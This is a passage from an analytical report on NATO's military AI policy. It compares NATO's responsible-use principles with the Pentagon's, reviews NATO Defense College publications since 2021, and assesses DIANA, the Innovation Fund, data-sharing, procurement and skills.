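| Governability | Governable | NATO adds appropriate interaction between people and machines |
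| Bias mitigation | Equitable | NATO names the task instead of the goal |

The wording is often nearly identical. Both texts include the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both require "explicit, well-defined" uses for each system ("use cases" in NATO's version), the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. This much overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

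The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon, had drafted the American principles over 15 months from July 2018. It held public consultations, expert discussions and a tabletop exercise. Officials from close partner countries took part in the consultations, so some allies knew the ideas before the Pentagon adopted them.

The Pentagon continued these talks through its AI Partnership for Defense. Delegations from 13 countries, seven of them NATO members at the time, attended the first meeting in September 2020. American wording had also reached NATO headquarters before *NATO-Mation* came out. In the November 2020 article that NATO published, the Innovation Unit's deputy head described governability in almost the same terms as the Pentagon and the later strategy.

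France may have had more influence on the principle of lawfulness. Hill lists three French principles for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control and the responsibility of human commanders. The deputy head's article also referred to 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons from United Nations talks. All 30 of NATO's members in 2021 had to agree, so it would have been natural for negotiators to start with the American text and add language that governments had already accepted elsewhere.

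The idea that NATO needed principles at all already had powerful backers inside the Alliance, so the College could at most have helped to make the case. In 2018 Lanata's predecessor, General Denis Mercier, warned NATO's senior civilian and military leaders that legal, ethical and political differences could "endanger our capacity to operate together", as Stanley-Lockman recounts. The technology roadmap also included "legal and ethical norms" before the College published its main study.

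### The roadmap, DIANA and the fund

The evidence that the College shaped the 2019 technology roadmap is even weaker. Gilli's first brief came out in February of that year, early enough to have had some influence. But the German Marshall Fund credits the first version of the roadmap to Allied Command Transformation, and NATO's leaders had begun discussing these technologies in 2018. Hill records that the command was describing the roadmap publicly by June 2019, which would have left about four months for a short brief to change it. Gilli's general call to prepare for AI also barely covered the other technologies in the roadmap.

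There is better evidence of influence for DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. The NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies' *Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that the group's twelve outside experts called for a network of innovation accelerators, which became part of DIANA. They then contributed to DIANA's charter and recommended connecting it to existing test centres. They also proposed a fund that would take shares in companies and helped NATO officials design it. By the end of 2021, 21 members had signed up to the fund.

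The experts were describing their own success, so their account should be treated with some caution. But they had an official role and made specific proposals beforehand, and NATO then created bodies much like those they had proposed. The German Marshall Fund also reports that Stoltenberg's February 2021 plan for defence innovation built on recommendations from this group and from the separate group advising him on NATO's future. The nearest idea in Gilli's conference report was the AI champion, which would have helped member governments, whereas DIANA and the fund support companies.

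## What has the College said since 2021 about carrying out the strategy?

The College has published very little since 2021 on how NATO is carrying out its AI strategy. Its papers have dealt with related subjects, such as Russia's view of new technologies and the use of AI in nuclear systems. Most of the useful evidence comes from think tanks and NATO officials, who describe problems with data and organisation much like those the College's researchers foresaw before the strategy. There is less evidence about a shortage of skilled people.

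### What NATO has done since 2021

In October 2022 defence ministers set up the Data and AI Review Board to put the Principles of Responsible Use into practice, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. The board started with a certification standard for responsible AI, meant to help companies and governments check that a project follows the principles. The 2021 summary does not specify who decides what is "appropriate", and a good standard could replace that word with tests. For governability, for example, an assessor could ask a developer to show that an operator can switch a system off before it does harm. But national governments still decide what their forces buy and how strictly to test it.

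The ministers also endorsed a plan for autonomous systems, which promises a coherent approach in line with the Alliance's values and international law.

NATO revised the AI strategy in July 2024. It kept the six principles but paid more attention to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. The first strategy came out a year before ChatGPT. NATO also warned about AI-generated disinformation and called for an Alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI, using DIANA's test centres among others. It had been more tentative about those centres in 2021.

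At the Hague summit in June 2025, NATO leaders adopted the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which covers all new technologies. Members agreed to generally take no more than 24 months to adopt a new product. That would be very fast for a ship or an aircraft, but it is slow for AI. A ministry could meet the deadline and still give its soldiers a model that several newer ones have surpassed, unless the contract lets it replace the model along the way.

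NATO can move faster when it wants to. In 2025 it bought Maven Smart System NATO, an AI-enabled planning and command system made by the American company Palantir, about six months after setting out its requirements. This is a much more serious use of AI than sorting documents. But one purchase for NATO's own command doesn't show that 32 defence ministries can move as quickly.

DIANA, the accelerator, has grown quickly, from 44 companies in its first programme to 150 in the 2026 one. NATO leaders endorsed its charter and first sites in June 2022, and it opened a European office at Imperial College London in March 2023, according to NATO. The NATO Innovation Fund announced its first direct investments in June 2024. They included Fractile, a British company designing AI chips, and ARX Robotics, a German maker of unmanned ground vehicles.

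These figures are weak evidence about the AI strategy. Many of DIANA's companies work on other things, such as energy or undersea sensing, and joining the programme does not mean a company has received a military order. The fund makes long-term investments, so it is too early to judge its results. A better test is whether armed forces buy the products. DIANA reports that one of its companies, Lobster Robotics, signed a contract with the Dutch defence ministry during the Hague summit. The contract was for a prototype, which is a promising start but well short of a large order.

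### What the College has published

The College kept publishing on AI after ministers adopted NATO's strategy. A month later, Fink (2021) examined Russian views of military AI in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, and the College returned to officer training in *Future warfare, future skills, future professional military education* (NATO Defense College, 2021). Both papers concern the setting in which NATO has to carry out the strategy, but they came too early to review the strategy itself.

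*Is Russia a threat in emerging and disruptive technologies?* (Zysk, 2022) was published in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, wrote that Russia's leaders consider the technological competition existential, believing that a country that fails to keep up with new technology will not survive. She expected these technologies to affect deterrence, arms control and the distribution of power between states, and thought they might increase Russia's military advantage over its competitors.

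Zysk's account differs from Gilli's 2019 brief, which suggested that Putin's remarks on AI might be a way of causing panic. If Zysk is right, Russia could invest heavily in AI even with a weak technological base. Fear of falling behind might also lead it to use systems before they are reliable, the danger that Gilli left out of the argument about escalation.

Zysk's brief is about Russia and does not assess NATO's AI policy. It is most relevant to the strategy's fourth aim, guarding against malicious use of AI by other states.

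In September 2022 the College published *NATO's New Strategic Concept*, a collection by six researchers on NATO's statement of its purpose and main tasks for the coming decade. In his introduction, Tardy (2022) asked how far the Concept would shape NATO's handling of emerging technologies, hybrid warfare, climate change and resilience. But the four points he drew from the collection were about the document's clarity, the Russian threat, China and the Alliance's internal cohesion, not technology. His criticism about cohesion is the most relevant to AI policy. Tardy found little in the Concept about how members' own governments and publics might weaken the Alliance from within, and an AI strategy that relies on members to share data and buy compatible systems also depends on cohesion.

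#### AI in nuclear systems

The College's most direct treatment of AI risk in these years came from outside its staff. In November 2024 Greene (2024), in *Controlling the danger*, discussed the use of AI in nuclear systems. He was a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He sorted the risks that researchers usually discuss into three groups:

- Technical risks are failures of the system itself. A warning system could mistake something harmless for a missile launch, and developers have almost no examples of real nuclear attacks to train it on.
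- Problems of human-machine teaming arise when people rely on a system too much or too little. An officer with a few minutes to decide may accept a false alarm or dismiss a correct one.
- Strategic stability concerns are about how governments react to each other. If a country fears that AI will help an enemy find its missile submarines, it may put its forces on higher alert or build more weapons.

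Better testing can reduce the technical risks, but it does much less for strategic stability, because a system that finds submarines reliably would be more threatening to the other side than one that often fails.

Greene listed three possible remedies: international political declarations, reporting at the United Nations, and a treaty limited to AI-enabled nuclear weapons. Declarations are the easiest to agree on because they are not binding. Nine days after the paper came out, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was useful, but it covers only the final decision. AI could still influence that decision by interpreting the warning data or ranking the options that a leader sees.

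Governments would learn more about each other's systems from reporting, though states are secretive about nuclear command. A treaty would be formally stronger but very hard to verify. Inspectors can't establish what software a command centre runs as easily as they can count missiles, and the state could change the software after they left.

Greene's paper, on a related subject, proposes remedies that would work through the United Nations or agreements between governments, and none depends on the AI strategy or the Review Board. NATO could help its members agree on a common position, but its three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, control their own weapons. Still, the paper covers a use of AI for which the principles of reliability and governability would matter more than for almost any other.

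#### Forecasting and buying

Two later papers deal with how NATO decides what to develop and buy. In one of them, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (May 2025), Kott and Perconti reported that forecasts of military technology were right at least 76 per cent of the time, with the exact figure depending on what counts as accurate. They concluded that long-term forecasts can help NATO manage military research.

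Connable (2026) argued in *Betting on blue* that good acquisition decisions need a sound forecasting method and data from real wars, and that NATO lacks an adequate basis for such decisions, at least for land warfare. Without a worldwide understanding of land warfare, NATO may fail to buy the best equipment even for a war against Russia. He used a new database of ground combat to show what planners can learn from many cases over a long period, and thought that better data and methods were readily available.

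The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Kott and Perconti studied whether people can predict which technologies will exist, while Connable examined what armies will need in a war. A planner could correctly predict a new drone and still buy too many of them or use them badly. An average accuracy of 76 per cent also gives little reason to trust forecasts about AI, which has progressed much faster since 2019 than most people expected.

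Neither paper assesses NATO's AI policy, but Connable identifies a clear gap in the evidence about past combat. This differs from the data shortage that the College discussed before 2021, which was mostly about members not sharing the data they had. The gap still matters for AI, because anyone training or testing a model for land war needs good records of past land wars. According to his acknowledgements, NATO's Head of Net Assessment reviewed the first draft, so at least one official at headquarters read the paper closely.

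#### The 2025 workshop on innovation

The College came closest to discussing how NATO is carrying out its plans at a workshop on 13 June 2025. Massimo Artini, the newly elected vice president of DIANA, gave the keynote speech. Staff of the NATO Innovation Fund and of the headquarters division responsible for innovation took part, along with Italian officials and defence companies. According to the College's *The NDC Research Division Explores NATO's and Italy's Approaches to Defence Innovation* (2025), participants discussed the need for a culture of experimentation and investment in "deep tech" companies, which are built on difficult science or engineering.

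These were the right people to ask about delays, failed projects and companies that never won a contract, but the College's short public account lists no such problems. Artini's best-known line from the day, that defence innovation is "no longer a luxury", is a call for more innovation, not an assessment of what DIANA has achieved. Much of the programme was about Italy's experience, with the aim of drawing lessons for NATO. The interest in experiments is in line with the College's earlier advice to start with small trials.

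### No published review of the strategy

No title in the College's publication lists from November 2024 to July 2026 refers to the AI strategy, the Review Board, DIANA or the fund. Nor does any title in the College's *The War Series* since 2023 or *The Future Series* since late 2022. Web searches for College papers on AI, innovation, DIANA and the fund found no assessment either. The lists omit a few titles and cover only part of 2022, and a broader study could include a few pages on the subject, but a major College review of the strategy would be hard to miss.

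The College has published on other subjects, including a science fiction anthology and a graphic novel about NATO in 2099, scenarios for 2028 and 2030, and an imaginary magazine from 2031 with pictures made by ChatGPT. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who wrote much of its early work on AI, contributed a paper in 2025 on climate change and hunting submarines. In October 2025 the College hosted a foresight conference with Allied Command Transformation. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AFC 25 report* (2026), the sessions covered great power relations, early signs of change, reserves and the will to fight.

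Several things may explain the lack of a review. The Research Division is small, and its director's field is foresight. Much of what a reviewer would need, such as the full strategy and test results, is not public. It may also be awkward for a NATO school to assess NATO's ministers. Some of the discussion probably takes place in private. One session of the October conference, on turning foresight into future forces, was classified.

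The College still missed an opportunity by not publicly comparing its researchers' predictions with the results. Their predictions about what would hold NATO back were fairly specific, and they have better access to officials than most think tanks do. A comparison would have been useful to the Alliance, even if parts of it had been uncomfortable.

### Data

Outside experts and NATO officials now report a shortage of usable data much like the one the College had expected. At the end of 2025 Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said that members already had enough sensors to track many threats from the air. But the data sat in incompatible systems that could not share it in real time, according to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025). In *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026), written for the Atlantic Council, Zuber and Herr likewise found critical gaps in how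 NATO combines intelligence and how fast it responds. They thought its systems suited occasional crises better than constant pressure from Russia.

The argument from complements applies here too. The problem matters more as AI improves, because a model that could compare radar tracks from ten countries within seconds is no help if it receives tracks from only two.

Goffus proposes replacing closed systems tied to particular networks with a common data layer built on cloud computing. That would deal with the technical half of the problem, but the other half is permission to share the data. *NATO's GEOINT Imperative* (Zoldi, 2026) reports that Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, spoke in 2026 about moving intelligence across 32 nations with 32 classification systems. If a country's rules forbid it to release a satellite image, a shared cloud does not change those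 rules. Gilli's working group made much the same point in 2020.

*Tactical datalinks*, by College fellow Withington (2026), gives a more hopeful example. It calls NATO's work on datalinks one of the Alliance's great unsung successes. Aircraft, ships and ground units exchange information through these encrypted connections, and Withington wanted NATO to apply lessons from them to its future networks. He is right that the Alliance has solved a problem of this kind before, but governments will find it harder to agree on sharing data for AI. A datalink carries a limited set of messages in a format agreed in advance, while AI systems are most useful with large and varied collections of data.

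The connections are also vulnerable, because an enemy can jam the signal and stop data from reaching a model at headquarters. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argued that NATO's advantage will come from integrating AI across its whole digital backbone, and that winning requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum, which includes the radio frequencies that drones and sensors use. This is close to Gilli's argument in 2019, which gave bandwidth for drone video as an example of a complement. Kunertova may overstate how much depends on the spectrum, since armed forces can increasingly run AI on the drone itself, which reduces its need for the link, although a commander who has to combine reports from a whole front still depends on it.

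### Organisation and money

The College's researchers also expected NATO to have trouble organising itself to use new technology, and Thomas McSorley, DIANA's general counsel, largely agrees. He said in November 2025 that nobody doubted the technology, the funding or the need. "The real challenge is connecting supply and demand," he said, as quoted in Innovation Origins' *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* (2025). A start-up may have a good product but not know which office could buy it, and the officer who needs it may never have heard of the company. Even when they meet, a small company can run out of money before a ministry finishes its purchasing procedure.

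In response, NATO's DIANA has set up a Rapid Adoption Service to guide companies towards military buyers. McSorley has called for simpler, shorter procurement, which is also a commitment in the Rapid Adoption Action Plan. This is sensible, but DIANA cannot sign contracts for ministries, so the plan will succeed only if national officials change how they buy.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, had studied members' willingness to make DIANA and the fund work. It saw the fund as a way to support technologies that take too long and cost too much for ordinary investors. EU Cyber Direct's *NATO Defence Innovation and Deep Tech*, a summary of the study, puts most of the responsibility on the members, which would have to coordinate and address problems of governance, financing, political will and mindset. Carnegie found that members had become more willing and were setting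 up ways to govern the new bodies, but it was more reserved about finance.

That was in 2023, before DIANA's first companies had started. DIANA's growth since then suggests that the willingness was real. McSorley's confidence about funding also suggests that money has become less of an obstacle, although he works for DIANA and has reason to be optimistic. Mindset seems to have remained a problem the longest, roughly as Lanata expected in 2020.

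### Skilled people

It is harder to say whether the College was right about talent. The NATO Advisory Group on EDTs made developing talent one of the main themes of its report for 2021, so the concern was common when the strategy came out. But when Goffus and McSorley described what holds NATO back now, they pointed to incompatible systems and slow procurement and did not single out a lack of specialists.

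AI may have eased part of the shortage, but the need to train commanders has probably grown. Kunertova argued that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation but does not create new kinds of vulnerability. The second claim is debatable, because an enemy can mislead an AI agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, and older software has no close equivalent to this weakness. Whether or not the vulnerabilities are new, officers need to know how these systems fail.
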